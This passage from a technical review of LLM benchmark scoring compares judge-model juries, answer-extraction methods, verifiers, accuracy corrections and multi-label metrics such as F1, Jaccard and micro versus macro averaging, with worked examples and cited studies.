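The main drawbacks of this approach are that it takes a lot of labour and makes scores hard to compare. Somebody has to write, test and maintain 45 metrics, and a score of 0.6 might mean 60% of answers were right or most were near misses. Chen and colleagues publish results by skill, input and output format as well as an overall score. These breakdowns help developers find weaknesses, but tasks grouped by skill may still use several different metrics.

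### Judge models for all open-ended tasks

Two of the largest recent experiments with judge models are in medicine, partly because so much medical work consists of writing. One of them, *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), assembled 35 benchmarks with help from 29 clinicians. It uses exact match, F1 and similar metrics for the 22 benchmarks with predefined answers. For the 13 that require free text, such as clinical notes, a jury of three language models grades each response against criteria written for the task, and the score is the average of their grades.

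In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) followed their lead with a suite of 30 public benchmarks. They scored 19 with programs and the rest, which are open-ended, with judge models, usually two per benchmark. They dropped the older metrics because word overlap penalizes synonyms and abbreviations, which are common in medicine, while BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, handles synonyms better but lacks a modern language model's knowledge of the world. By either measure, a response that recommends 50 milligrams instead of 5 is almost identical to the reference answer, but the error could be dangerous.

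The argument is persuasive, but the evidence that the jury did better in practice is limited. Bedi and colleagues compared its grades with clinicians' ratings of 56 responses. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect.

| Scorer | All 56 responses | 31 from ACI-Bench | 25 from MEDIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury of three models | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
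| ROUGE-L | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Clinicians with each other | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury matches clinicians' judgement better than the older metrics do. The jury does lead when the two datasets are combined, but ROUGE-L beat it on ACI-Bench, which asks for clinical notes, and BERTScore beat it on MEDIQA. The 95% confidence intervals for the combined figures are also wide, from 0.10 to 0.69 for the jury and from 0.05 to 0.67 for BERTScore. There were too few responses to tell which of the two is better. The researchers also put each rater's scores on a common scale before comparing them, so we can't tell from the result whether the jury was too generous.

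Generous grading by the jury would matter because Bedi and colleagues compare scores across kinds of work. Models scored 0.74 to 0.85 on clinical notes and 0.76 to 0.89 on communication with patients, but only 0.53 to 0.63 on administration. The researchers attribute the difference to models' strength in natural language. That may well be right, but the high-scoring categories are also the ones with a lot of free text for the jury to grade. The same difficulty makes CIF-Bench's scores for role-playing and translation impossible to compare.

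A jury can also cost far more than the test itself. Running GPT-4o mini on all 35 benchmarks cost at most about $39, while grading its free-text responses cost up to $766. Chandak and colleagues found that matching added little cost, but their matcher only had to compare a response with a short reference answer. Three large models cost more because they read long clinical documents and apply detailed criteria. Warner and colleagues kept costs down by choosing small and medium-sized judges. They ran 61 models on the program-scored benchmarks and 12 on the open-ended ones.

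Their results differ sharply between the two halves. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the program-scored benchmarks but eighth of 12 on the open-ended ones, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 took the top two places. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was one of the judges on nearly every open-ended benchmark, so the scores may be biased towards OpenAI's models. But a Google model was the second judge on many of them, and Gemini still came eighth. The models may instead have different strengths, and only human grading of the same responses could show which explanation is right.

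Warner and colleagues also found that some new judge models have enough medical knowledge to correct poor reference answers, and they call this both a benefit and an issue. If the reference answer is wrong, a judge that rejects it gives a fairer score. But a judge could also reject a correct one, and two teams with different judges would then in effect be scoring against different reference answers. A team could log every case where the judge rejected the reference, then have an expert check those cases and fix the benchmark.

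Benchmarks of complex instructions differ in similar ways. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* lists IFEval as scored only by rules, MT-Bench and StructFlowBench as scored by judge models, and ComplexBench and FollowBench as hybrids. A hybrid can count words with a program and use a judge to assess tone, but some of the judge's inconsistency still affects its scores. When the same judge graded the same outputs several times with different random seeds, scores varied by up to 2%, enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

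### How the schemes compare

Cost is seldom the deciding factor between these schemes, since most are much cheaper than a jury of large models. The harder choice is between covering many kinds of task and having scores that mean the same thing on each. The table adds CIF-Bench's scheme and answer matching for comparison.

| Scheme | Comparability between tasks | Cost of scoring | Reproducibility | Range of tasks |
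|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overlap metric | Poor, because the score for guessing varies by task | Almost nothing | Exact for stored responses | Wide on paper, but unsuited to creative tasks and weak on rewriting |
| Multiple choice | Good, if readers allow for chance | Almost nothing, though models write longer responses | Exact for stored responses | Tasks with a right option |
| Answer matching | Good, since each item is right or wrong | Small | Good if the matcher is an open model that anyone can keep | Questions with one right answer in any wording |
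| One metric per output type | Poor between types | Moderate, with a judge for three of four types | Depends on access to the same judge | Wide, but some tasks fit no type |
| Metric chosen by each task's author | Poor | Heavy work at the start, then little for program-scored tasks | Exact where a program scores stored responses | Very wide |
| Judges for open-ended tasks, programs for the rest | Poor between the two halves | High with several large judges | Depends on access to the same judges | Very wide |

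## When is accuracy the right metric, and how is the label found in the answer?

All of these schemes except the single overlap metric use accuracy for at least some tasks. Accuracy, the share of items a model gets right, works well on a single-label task if each item has exactly one correct label, all mistakes are about equally serious, and readers know what score a model could get by guessing. If any of these conditions fails, a useless model can get an impressive score.

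### Uneven labels and uneven costs

Suppose 90 of 100 hotel reviews are positive and 10 are negative. A program that always answers "positive" has an accuracy of 90% without reading a word. Balanced accuracy exposes the trick by working out accuracy for each label separately and then averaging the results:

balanced accuracy = (share of positive reviews labeled correctly + share of negative reviews labeled correctly) / 2

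The program's balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as coin flips would get on average. A real model that correctly labels 80 of the positive reviews and 8 of the negative ones has a lower accuracy than the program, 88%, but a higher balanced accuracy, 84%. The hotel would prefer the real model, which ranks first only on balanced accuracy. With more than two labels, balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each label.

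However, balanced accuracy depends heavily on a few rare items. In this example, one negative review moves the score by 5 points and one positive review by about 0.6. A missed negative review therefore lowers the score nine times as much as a false alarm, only because positive reviews are nine times as common.

The hotel may know how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose one model misses 8 complaints and flags 2 happy guests by mistake, while another misses 2 complaints and flags 8 happy guests. Both have an accuracy of 90%. If a missed complaint costs $50 in lost business and a false alarm costs $5 in staff time, the first model's mistakes cost $410 and the second's cost $140. When the hotel knows these costs, total cost is a better metric than accuracy. A designer who doesn't know the costs can at least collect equal numbers of items for each label, which makes accuracy and balanced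 accuracy equal.

### Correcting for guesses

An accuracy of 62% is decent on questions with four options but poor on questions with two. The usual correction has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The corrected score is 0.49 with four options, where chance is 0.25, but only 0.24 with two. A designer who averages accuracy over tasks with different numbers of labels should correct each score first, or the tasks with fewer labels will raise the average just because they are easier to guess. Balanced accuracy is easy to correct because its chance level is always one divided by the number of labels, even when some labels are more common than others.

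The formula assumes that a model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer. Chandak and colleagues' small model did better than chance on MMLU without seeing the questions. A designer can measure the real floor the same way, by withholding the questions and scoring the model's answers.

### Four ways to find the label

None of these calculations helps if the scoring program misreads the answers. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the reading into two steps. The scorer first chooses the final answer from all the candidates in the response, then decides whether it is equivalent to the reference answer, allowing for differences such as "one hundred" and "100". An error in either step can cause the scorer to reject a correct answer.

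Pattern matching is the method that takes the least compute. The prompt tells the model to end with a phrase such as "Final answer: positive", and a program searches for the phrase and compares what follows with the reference answer. Models often vary the wording, so the program may also try looser patterns. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) describes a program that looks first for an explicit final answer, then for "answer:", then for "answer is". Some of its patterns match text without any such cue, so they could pick up a number from the middle of the reasoning, but a manual check of every item found no such errors.

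Another method compares the probabilities of the options and ignores the written answer. As it writes, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). After a question with options A to D, the evaluator records as the answer whichever of the four letters has the highest probability of being the first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that this made sense for early models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions too poorly for evaluators to interpret their text.

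Scoring by the most likely first letter suits chat models much less well, because their responses may begin with "Sure" or an explanation. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that this letter differed from the written answer on 51.4% of MMLU questions for Llama 2 7B Chat. The model's accuracy was 34.9% when scored by first letter and 41.0% when scored by written answer. The mismatch fell to 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

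*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on 36 newer models, choosing the candidate answer to which the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt. Average accuracy on MMLU was 39.9%, compared with 62.0% for written answers. Time to reason explains little of the gap, since models that had to write the answer immediately still reached 59.4%.

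The other two methods use a language model to read the response. A judge model is a general-purpose model with a grading prompt. It can extract the answer for a program to compare, or judge the answer itself, as in answer matching. A trained verifier is a model, often a small one, that has learned to do this from labeled examples, and it may not need many. When Wang and colleagues tested ways to identify which option a response to an opinion survey had chosen, string matching was right 55% of the time. Mistral 7B was right 72% of the time with four examples in its prompt, 96% after training on 80 labeled responses, and 99% after training on 1,000.

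### Refusals, hedges and double answers

These methods can give different scores to the same awkward response. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses unusually detailed rules for such cases to train a verifier. The table applies the closest of these rules to four responses to the sentiment item, whose reference answer is "positive".

| Response | Pattern matching | Option probabilities | CompassVerifier's rules | Judge model |
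|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't judge a guest's feelings." | Wrong, since nothing matches | Right or wrong, depending on the likelier label | Invalid | Depends on whether the prompt allows a third verdict |
| "It's hard to say. Final answer: positive" | Right | Hedge has no effect | Right | Right, if the prompt says to grade only the final answer |
| "Final answer: positive, negative" | Wrong under exact match, right if the program accepts the label anywhere | Picks one label | Wrong | Depends on the prompt |
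| "The guest was happy overall." | Wrong, since nothing matches | Form has no effect | Wrong if the question demanded a form, otherwise right | Right, if the prompt says to grade meaning |

Option probabilities are especially misleading for refusals. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, yet the first-letter method still scored it on them. Pattern matching errs in the other direction by treating a refusal the same as a confident mistake.

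A third verdict keeps them apart. *Probing Memes in LLMs* takes its grading prompt from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and has GPT-4.1 mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Suppose two models each label 60 of 100 reviews correctly, but one gets the other 40 wrong while the other gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Both have an accuracy of 60%, though the second is more trustworthy. An old rule from school exams subtracts a penalty for wrong answers only:

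score = right − wrong / (number of options − 1)

With two labels, the first model gets 60 − 40 = 20 points and the second gets 60 − 20 = 40. For a model that answers every question, this score equals the corrected accuracy above.

The third verdict, invalid, needs care because graders could easily disagree about whether a response is invalid or incorrect. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, a response that asks for more information is invalid, but one that reasons at length and concludes that the question is unanswerable is incorrect. Responses that stop halfway or repeat themselves endlessly are also invalid, and general-purpose judges often miss them. GPT-4o judged 76.4% of responses correctly when it had two verdicts to choose from, but only 67.7% when it also had to identify invalid responses.

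### How pattern matching changes a ranking

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also measured how much pattern matching distorts scores. They gave their 36 open-weight models 15 tasks: six multiple-choice, four that required an answer from a passage, and five in mathematics. Each prompt asked the model to end with "Final answer: X". A program compared the text after "Final answer:" with the reference answer, using exact match for multiple choice, ROUGE-L for passages, and a formula checker called Math-Verify for mathematics.

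To check the program's verdicts, the researchers had a larger model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, label all the answers as right or wrong, and 11 people graded a sample. The people and the model agreed on 97.5% of 3,212 annotations. A third of the disagreements were over answers that could reasonably be marked either way, and people misread answers slightly more often than the model did. The labels are good enough to reveal errors of ten or twenty points, but not to separate two graders that differ by one point.

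Pattern matching failed in two ways. In a parsing failure, the program can't find the phrase "Final answer". Llama-3 1B, for instance, correctly explained what "ISA" stood for in a passage but never wrote the phrase. In a matching failure, the program finds the phrase but doesn't recognize what follows. Falcon-3 7B correctly answered 45 to a geometry problem, but the program rejected the answer because it was inside a LaTeX box command.

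| Model and tasks | Effect of parsing failures on accuracy (points) | Effect of matching on accuracy (points) | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −0.5 | −23.3 | Down 17.6 places |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | −0.2 | +0.5 | Up 6.2 places |
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −29.0 | −1.4 | Down 13.3 places |
| Gemma-3 27B, passages | 0.0 | −28.7 | Down 2.1 places |

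Qwen-3 32B nearly always wrote the phrase, but often in a form that exact match rejected, and it fell 26 places on GPQA's science questions as a result. Llama-3 70B had the opposite problem, leaving its answers unparsable on 92% of the MATH dataset, compared with 18.5% for Llama-3 8B, so a designer can't assume that a larger model's answers will be easier to parse.

Gemma-3 27B lost more points than Qwen-3 32B but fell only two places in the ranking, because nearly every model lost many points on passages. On multiple choice, some models lost more than 20 points and others none, so the ranking partly reflected how each model formatted its answers.

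A better program would avoid some of this damage. The one in the study took everything after "Final answer:". If Qwen-3 32B often added the option's text after the letter, a program that kept only the letter would have recovered many of its answers. But good patterns are hard to write. Chen and colleagues ran six existing scoring programs on the multiple-choice responses in the xVerify test set, and the share of correct verdicts ranged from 18% to 75%. Designers who use pattern matching should read a sample of the rejected answers from every model, since models may format their answers very differently.

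### A small encoder as the grader

As an alternative, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained an encoder, a type of model that reads a whole text at once. It outputs the probability that an answer is correct instead of writing a reply. The encoder has only 210 million parameters, and they trained it on about a million labeled examples, each with a question, a response and a reference answer. The table shows how often each method's verdicts matched the labels. The middle column is for a hybrid that uses the encoder only when the program can't find the phrase.

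| Tasks | Pattern matching | Hybrid | Encoder alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Passages | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

On SQuAD-v2, one of the passage tasks, pattern matching graded 72.3% of answers correctly and the encoder 89.3%. The hybrid gains little because it fixes only parsing failures, and most of the errors were matching failures. Pattern matching mostly errs by rejecting right answers, so sending every answer it rejects to the encoder would probably work better.

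The encoder did about as well as judge models up to 70 times its size, though the comparison somewhat favors it. It did better than Gemma-3 12B on SQuAD-v2 and HotpotQA, two passage tasks the encoder was trained on, but worse on CoQA (88.2% against 90.0%) and DROP (88.2% against 92.5%), which it was not trained on. The researchers also used Nemotron's labels both to train the encoder and to score it, so it may have learned the larger model's mistakes. This can't matter much overall, because if people and Nemotron agree on 97.5% of answers, the encoder's accuracy against human labels can be at most 2.5 points lower than its accuracy against Nemotron's.

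Without the question, the encoder's accuracy on passages fell to 84.2%, but it hardly changed on the other tasks. For a single-label task with clear labels, comparing the response with the reference answer may therefore be enough. The required phrase was also unnecessary, as a version trained on responses in any format correctly graded 97.6% of free-form multiple-choice answers. Grading takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor, so computing time is no longer much of a reason to prefer pattern matching.

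### Why did BLEURT do so badly?

The study also tested BLEURT, the similarity metric that CIF-Bench uses for semantic-match tasks. Its verdicts were less accurate than coin flips, at 23.8% on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and 26.4% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

The models' own accuracy explains these numbers. They answered 76.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 73.6% of the GSM8K problems correctly, so a grader that rejected every answer would be right 23.8% and 26.4% of the time. BLEURT must have rejected almost every answer. On AIME25, a mathematics competition where the models got 14.4% right, the same behavior gave it a seemingly good accuracy of 85.3%. Its balanced accuracy would have been close to 50% on all three benchmarks.

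The researchers counted an answer as correct if BLEURT's similarity score was above 0.5. A similarity score of 0.5 has no special meaning, although 0.5 is a natural cut-off for a probability. Many of the references were also a single letter or number, which gave BLEURT little text to compare. The researchers don't say whether BLEURT received the whole response or only the extracted answer. If it received the whole response, it was comparing paragraphs of reasoning with something like "B", so a low score was almost inevitable.

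A fairer test would choose the cut-off using a few hundred labeled answers, or check whether right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. The result is a good reason not to use BLEURT for single-label tasks without tuning the cut-off. But it is weak evidence about how well BLEURT works on restatements, where the response and the reference are both ordinary sentences and the benchmark needs no cut-off.

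### How reliable are other verifiers?

Chen and colleagues' xVerify is a family of verifiers with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. The researchers collected responses from 19 models to 24 datasets, including sentiment and topic classification. GPT-4o labeled every response twice, and people checked all the responses in the test sets. On classification, the smallest xVerify model was right 99.6% of the time, GPT-4o 97.4% and the most accurate scoring program 67.9%. The gap was smaller on datasets that xVerify had not trained on, where xVerify was right 98.5% of the time, GPT-4o 98.0% and the best program 91.6%.

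Asking GPT-4o to reason before giving its verdict raised the cost of grading the test set from $13.09 to $20.15. Its overall accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.0% on that set but fell slightly on the unfamiliar datasets. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also found that reasoning did not make their judge models more accurate, so designers can usually ask for a verdict alone.

Liu and colleagues then built a much harder test. From more than 1.3 million responses, they discarded those on which several models agreed about the verdict and had people label the rest. On the final 2,817 responses, the xVerify models averaged about 80%, GPT-4.1 scored 81.1% and CompassVerifier-32B scored 90.8%. Rejecting every response would have scored 61%, so 80% is a weaker result than it seems. But these are the hardest cases from a very large pool, so a verifier's error rate on an ordinary benchmark should be far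 lower than 20%.

CompassVerifier also had an advantage on this test because its training examples came from the same process and followed the same rules. Its lead was smaller on the hard part of *VerifyBench* (2025), a separate test of verifiers, where it scored 89.7% against 83.2% for the larger xVerify models. Long sequences remained difficult for every verifier. In one example, a model sorting 17 words alphabetically swapped "octennial" and "ocean", an error that a grader has to compare the answer word by word to notice.

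### Should a right answer in the wrong form count?

Some verdicts look like errors because people disagree about what the benchmark should reward. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important ability but argue that it should not distort measurements of knowledge or reasoning. *VerifyBench* similarly prompts its judge to ignore irrelevant details such as units, rounding and form of expression.

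There is good evidence that format demands can change what a test measures. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study, models that had to reply with only "Final answer: X" solved 43.1% of the GSM8K problems on average. When they could reason first and add the phrase at the end, they solved 73.6%, which means that much of the strict version's difficulty came from the ban on reasoning.

The case for marking a correct answer wrong because of its format is strongest in a benchmark of instruction following. Qwen-3 32B's prompt explicitly asked for the letter of the correct choice, so if the model wrote something else, it didn't follow the instruction. Liu and colleagues accept √8 in place of 2√2 when a question asks only for a value, but when a question asks for a simplified formula, they reject an equivalent one that is not fully simplified. This is surely right, since repeating √8 doesn't answer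 a question that asks for √8 to be simplified.

Whether a format requirement should count toward accuracy depends on who wants it. An instruction to "simplify" is part of the task, so an unsimplified answer is wrong. The prefix "Final answer:" is for the evaluator's convenience, so a model shouldn't lose accuracy for leaving it out. A user's demand for a one-word answer falls between these cases, so compliance with it should be scored separately from whether the label is correct.

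Graders can also disagree about how specific an answer must be. Under the grading guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024), graders should reject "December" when the reference answer is "December 20", but accept "December 20, in Paris" if the extra detail is not wrong. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, human graders were more lenient about missing detail than the judge model was. The judge rejected answers that people had accepted in 10.8% of all cases and accepted answers that people had rejected in only 0.9%. As a result, accuracy was 62.1% when graded by the judge and 72.0% when graded by people.

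Judges can also be too lenient. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found that a judge model was less strict than people when the answer was someone's job, partly because the response might list more or fewer jobs than the reference answer. Accuracy gives no partial credit for naming two of three jobs.

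## How should an answer with several labels be scored?

The instruction to list every topic in the hotel review has one complete answer, {cleanliness, staff, internet}, and many partly correct ones. Accuracy scores all of those as failures. To give partial credit, a designer has to decide how bad it is to omit a correct label compared with adding a wrong one.

### Scoring a single answer

Precision is the share of the given labels that are right, and recall is the share of the right labels that the model gives. For the answer "cleanliness, staff", precision is 2/2 = 1 and recall is 2/3 = 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

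F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same number comes from simple counts:

F1 = 2 × right labels given / (labels given + labels in the reference answer)

The F1 score for "cleanliness, staff" is 4 / (2 + 3) = 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so perfect precision can't make up for a recall near zero.

Jaccard overlap divides the number of labels that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either. Exact set match gives 1 if the two sets are identical, in any order, and 0 otherwise.

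| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard | Exact set match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| internet, staff, cleanliness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cleanliness, staff, internet, price | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0 |
| cleanliness, staff | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 |
| all six topics | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| price, food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exact set match suits tasks where an incomplete answer is useless, such as listing a guest's allergies for the kitchen. It becomes harsher as the list of possible labels grows. If a model decides correctly about each topic 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole set right for 74% of reviews when there are six topics to check but only 36% when there are twenty. *Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification* (2025) reports a sentiment classifier that made about 96.6% of its yes-or-no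 decisions correctly but got the whole set right for only about 31% of texts. The 96.6% also overstates how well the classifier works, because most labels don't apply to most texts and a model that never gave any labels would score well too.

Jaccard and F1 always rank two answers to the same item in the same order, because Jaccard equals F1 / (2 − F1). Their averages over several items can still rank two models differently, because Jaccard gives partly correct answers lower scores than F1 does. Suppose there are two reviews, each with three correct labels. One model labels one review perfectly and gets the other completely wrong, so it averages 0.50 on both metrics. A second model gives two right labels and two wrong ones for each review, so it averages 0.57 on F1 but 0.40 on Jaccard.

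### Why F1 rewards listing too much

If three of six topics apply to a review, a model that lists all six gets an F1 of 0.67 without reading the review. More generally, when a share b of the labels applies, listing every label scores 2b / (1 + b), which is 0.18 when a tenth of them apply. A benchmark should publish the score for listing every label next to its results.

Listing extra topics to be safe can raise F1 even for a model that does read the review. If the model assigns a topic probability p of being right, adding that topic to the answer adds 1 to the bottom of the count formula and, on average, 2p to the top, so F1 tends to rise whenever 2p is greater than the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a model with reliable probabilities should give a label whenever the label's probability is at least half the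 best F1 the model can achieve. If that best F1 is 0.6, the model should list any topic with at least a 30% chance of being right. If a model has no information about when a label applies, it maximizes expected F1 by applying that label to everything.

Lipton and colleagues had this problem when they assigned subject terms to biomedical articles from a list of 26,853 terms. When they tuned their system to maximize F1 averaged over labels, it gave several very rare terms, including "platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The system had no useful evidence about platypuses, so the best policy under that metric was to assign the term to many articles.

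The ratio of recall to precision shows whether a model lists too many labels, because it equals the number of labels the model gave divided by the number in the reference answers. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) reports this ratio for language models asked to flag illicit financial transactions. A third of the transactions were illicit, so a model that flagged every transaction would have a ratio of 3. Without examples in their prompts, six models had ratios between 2.91 and 3.00. Flagging every transaction gives an F1 of 0.50 on this data, which could be mistaken for moderate skill if a benchmark reported only F1.

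F1 also falls when right answers become rarer, even if the model's error rates stay the same. This complicates a comparison in *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026), which asked agents to find every relevant document in large collections. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, reached an F1 of 64.4% when about 5% of the documents were relevant. On samples of 100 documents, half of them relevant, the agents scored 93% to 94%. The researchers conclude that searching is much harder than classifying, but a classifier that recognizes 94% of relevant documents and wrongly accepts 6% of the others would also drop from an F1 of 94% on the balanced samples to 61% at 5%, without any searching. Recall is better evidence for their conclusion, since it doesn't depend on how rare the relevant documents are. For the two OpenAI agents, recall fell from 80% and 84% on a tenth of each collection to 48% and 53%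 as the collections grew.

### Averaging over several reviews

With more than one review, a designer can average F1 in at least three ways. Micro F1 pools all the labels from all the reviews and applies the count formula once. Macro F1 works out F1 for each label separately and averages over labels. Example-based F1 works out F1 for each review and averages over reviews. Take two models and three reviews:

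| Review | Reference answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cleanliness, staff, internet | cleanliness, staff, internet | staff |
| 2 | cleanliness, staff, price, food | cleanliness, staff | price, food |
| 3 | location | staff | location |

Model A gives six labels, five of them right, and the reference answers contain eight, so its micro F1 is 10 / (6 + 8) = 0.71. Its macro F1 is 0.47, the average of its F1 scores on six topics. It scores 1 each on cleanliness and internet, 0.80 on staff, and 0 on each of the three topics it never names. When F1 is calculated for each review instead, it scores 1, 0.67 and 0.

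| Average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Example-based F1 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Model A scores higher on micro F1 because it does well on the common topics. Model B scores higher on the other two because it finds rare topics and handles the short third review, which counts as much as the others when scores are averaged over reviews.

Micro and macro F1 can differ greatly. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), one method always predicted "earn", a common label for Reuters news stories, and scored 41.6 out of 100 on micro F1 but 10.9 on macro F1. Deciding about each label separately raised macro F1 to 38.2 and left micro F1 almost unchanged.

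Macro F1 depends heavily on which rare labels the designer keeps. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, Kasliwal and Singh (2026) trained models to find topics in eBay conversations between buyers and sellers. Their best model had a macro F1 of 0.473 over all topics and 0.602 over those with at least 1,000 training examples. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, so these scores measure agreement with GPT-4o. Weighted F1 is a compromise that averages over labels but gives common ones more weight. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) reports it with exact set match.

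Example-based F1 is the natural choice for most instruction-following benchmarks. It gives every item its own score, as accuracy does, and works when each item has a different list of options. Macro F1 is worth adding when the same labels recur across items and the rare ones matter.

### Two formulas called macro F1

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the name "macro F1", so a paper that reports it may leave readers unsure which one it used. One formula averages the F1 scores of the labels, as above. The other averages precision and recall separately over the labels, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021), for example, uses the second.

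The second formula can give a decent score to a terrible model. Suppose 100 of 10,200 reviews are positive. A model labels 10,100 reviews positive, including all 100 positive ones, and correctly labels the other 100 negative. Its accuracy is 2%. Precision is 0.01 and recall is 1 for "positive", while precision is 1 and recall is 0.01 for "negative". F1 is therefore 0.02 for each label, and the first formula gives 0.02. But average precision and average recall are both 0.505, so the second formula gives 0.505.

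Opitz and Burst proved that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first and that the gap can approach 0.5. The formulas can also rank models differently. When Opitz and Burst scored random guesses on 1,000 artificial datasets, with 95% of items in one class, the rank correlation between the two formulas was only 0.69. They recommend the first formula and ask researchers to at least state which one they used.

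The second has the advantage, according to Opitz's *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024), that random guessing has the same expected score, one divided by the number of classes, however common each class is. But this score can't be broken down by class, and developers usually want to know which labels cause errors.

Readers can sometimes work out which macro F1 formula a paper used. *Multi-Intent Recognition in Dialogue Understanding* (2025) reports a macro precision of 0.33, a macro recall of 0.49 and a macro F1 of 0.29 for one small model. The harmonic mean of that precision and recall is 0.39, so the paper must have used the first formula, which averages the F1 scores of the individual labels. *MuseBench* (2026) uses "macro" differently, for the average over questions, which most papers call example-based.

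### When models change places

Recent tests of language models contain real cases of the reversals in the example.

*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gave 27 models 1,604 "select all that apply" questions about news, law, medicine and other subjects. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 research questions, many of which ask for a list of everything that meets some conditions. A judge model matched the listed items to the reference answer. *TADDLE* (2026) asked models to identify which of six defects, if any, were in each of 90 machine-written peer reviews.

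| Benchmark | Models | First metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-BENCH | o3 / GPT-4.1 | Exact set match: 41.8% / 40.5% | Jaccard: 73.9% / 75.2% |
| DeepSearchQA | GPT-5 High / Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Exact set match: 59.4% / 56.6% | F1: 73.2% / 76.9% |
| TADDLE | DeepSeek V3.2 / Qwen3.5-Plus | Macro F1: 0.383 / 0.374 | Micro F1: 0.396 / 0.403 |

The reversal in DeepSearchQA fairly clearly comes from the kinds of errors each model made. GPT-5 found nothing right on 19.9% of the questions, compared with 12.8% for Gemini. Gemini found every right item but added wrong ones on 9.9% of questions, compared with 6.6% for GPT-5. F1 gives such answers most of the credit, while exact set match gives them none. But the leads are small. The margin of error on each exact-match figure is about 3 points, and TADDLE's 90 reviews are too few to separate two models that differ by less than 0.01.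 These results show that the choice of metric can decide which model ranks higher on a leaderboard, but they don't establish which model is better.

In SATA-BENCH, most models selected too few options. Llama 3.1 70B had a precision of 89.6% and a recall of 60.6%, and on average it chose about one option too few. Many of the failures came from choosing the wrong number of options. When Xu and colleagues told three models how many options were right, their average exact set match rose from 33.0% to 54.0%.

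Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, found that Llama 3 models chose labels one at a time, and that their probabilities gave little sign of whether another label would follow. The share of answers with several labels roughly tracked the share of such examples in the prompt. A designer who includes only single-label examples may therefore unintentionally lower a model's recall.

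### Invented labels, synonyms and duplicates

Language models write labels as text, so they can give labels that aren't on the list, such as "wifi" instead of "internet". A strict scoring program counts these as wrong.

Models in *CEI* (2026) had to pick one of eight emotions. Only 46 of 2,100 answers named something else, although GPT-5-mini did so 7.7% of the time. *CEI* mapped 44 of these answers to the nearest permitted emotion. Changing "frustration" to anger is reasonable, but ten answers of "sarcasm" were changed to disgust, which is much more doubtful because sarcasm isn't an emotion and could express several.

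*Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), a study of personal data in web traffic, uses a safer rule. Its program replaces an invalid label with the most similar valid one only if their similarity is above a set threshold, and otherwise rejects it. The designer of an instruction-following benchmark should also count how often each model gives labels outside the allowed list, because using only listed labels is part of the instruction.

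When a model writes its own labels instead of choosing from a list, synonyms must be merged somehow. In *LabelMate*, Johnston, Noei and colleagues (2026) let Llama 3.1 8B label 13,210 software issue reports freely. The model produced 8,020 different labels and used 62% of them only once. The researchers merged and pruned labels like these into a list of 275.

The scoring program should merge duplicate labels before it counts how many are right. Suppose the correct labels are cleanliness, wifi and staff, and a model answers "cleanliness, wifi, internet". Merging the last two leaves two right labels and an F1 of 0.80. A program that checks each label separately could count three right labels out of three and give a perfect score to an answer that leaves out staff.

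Sometimes a label marked wrong is correct but missing from the reference answer. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) examined 104 apparently wrong labels from a biomedical tagging task and found that the text supported 17.3% of them. Long label lists are especially prone to this problem because annotators overlook labels. Reading a sample of the "wrong" labels shows how far the benchmark understates precision.
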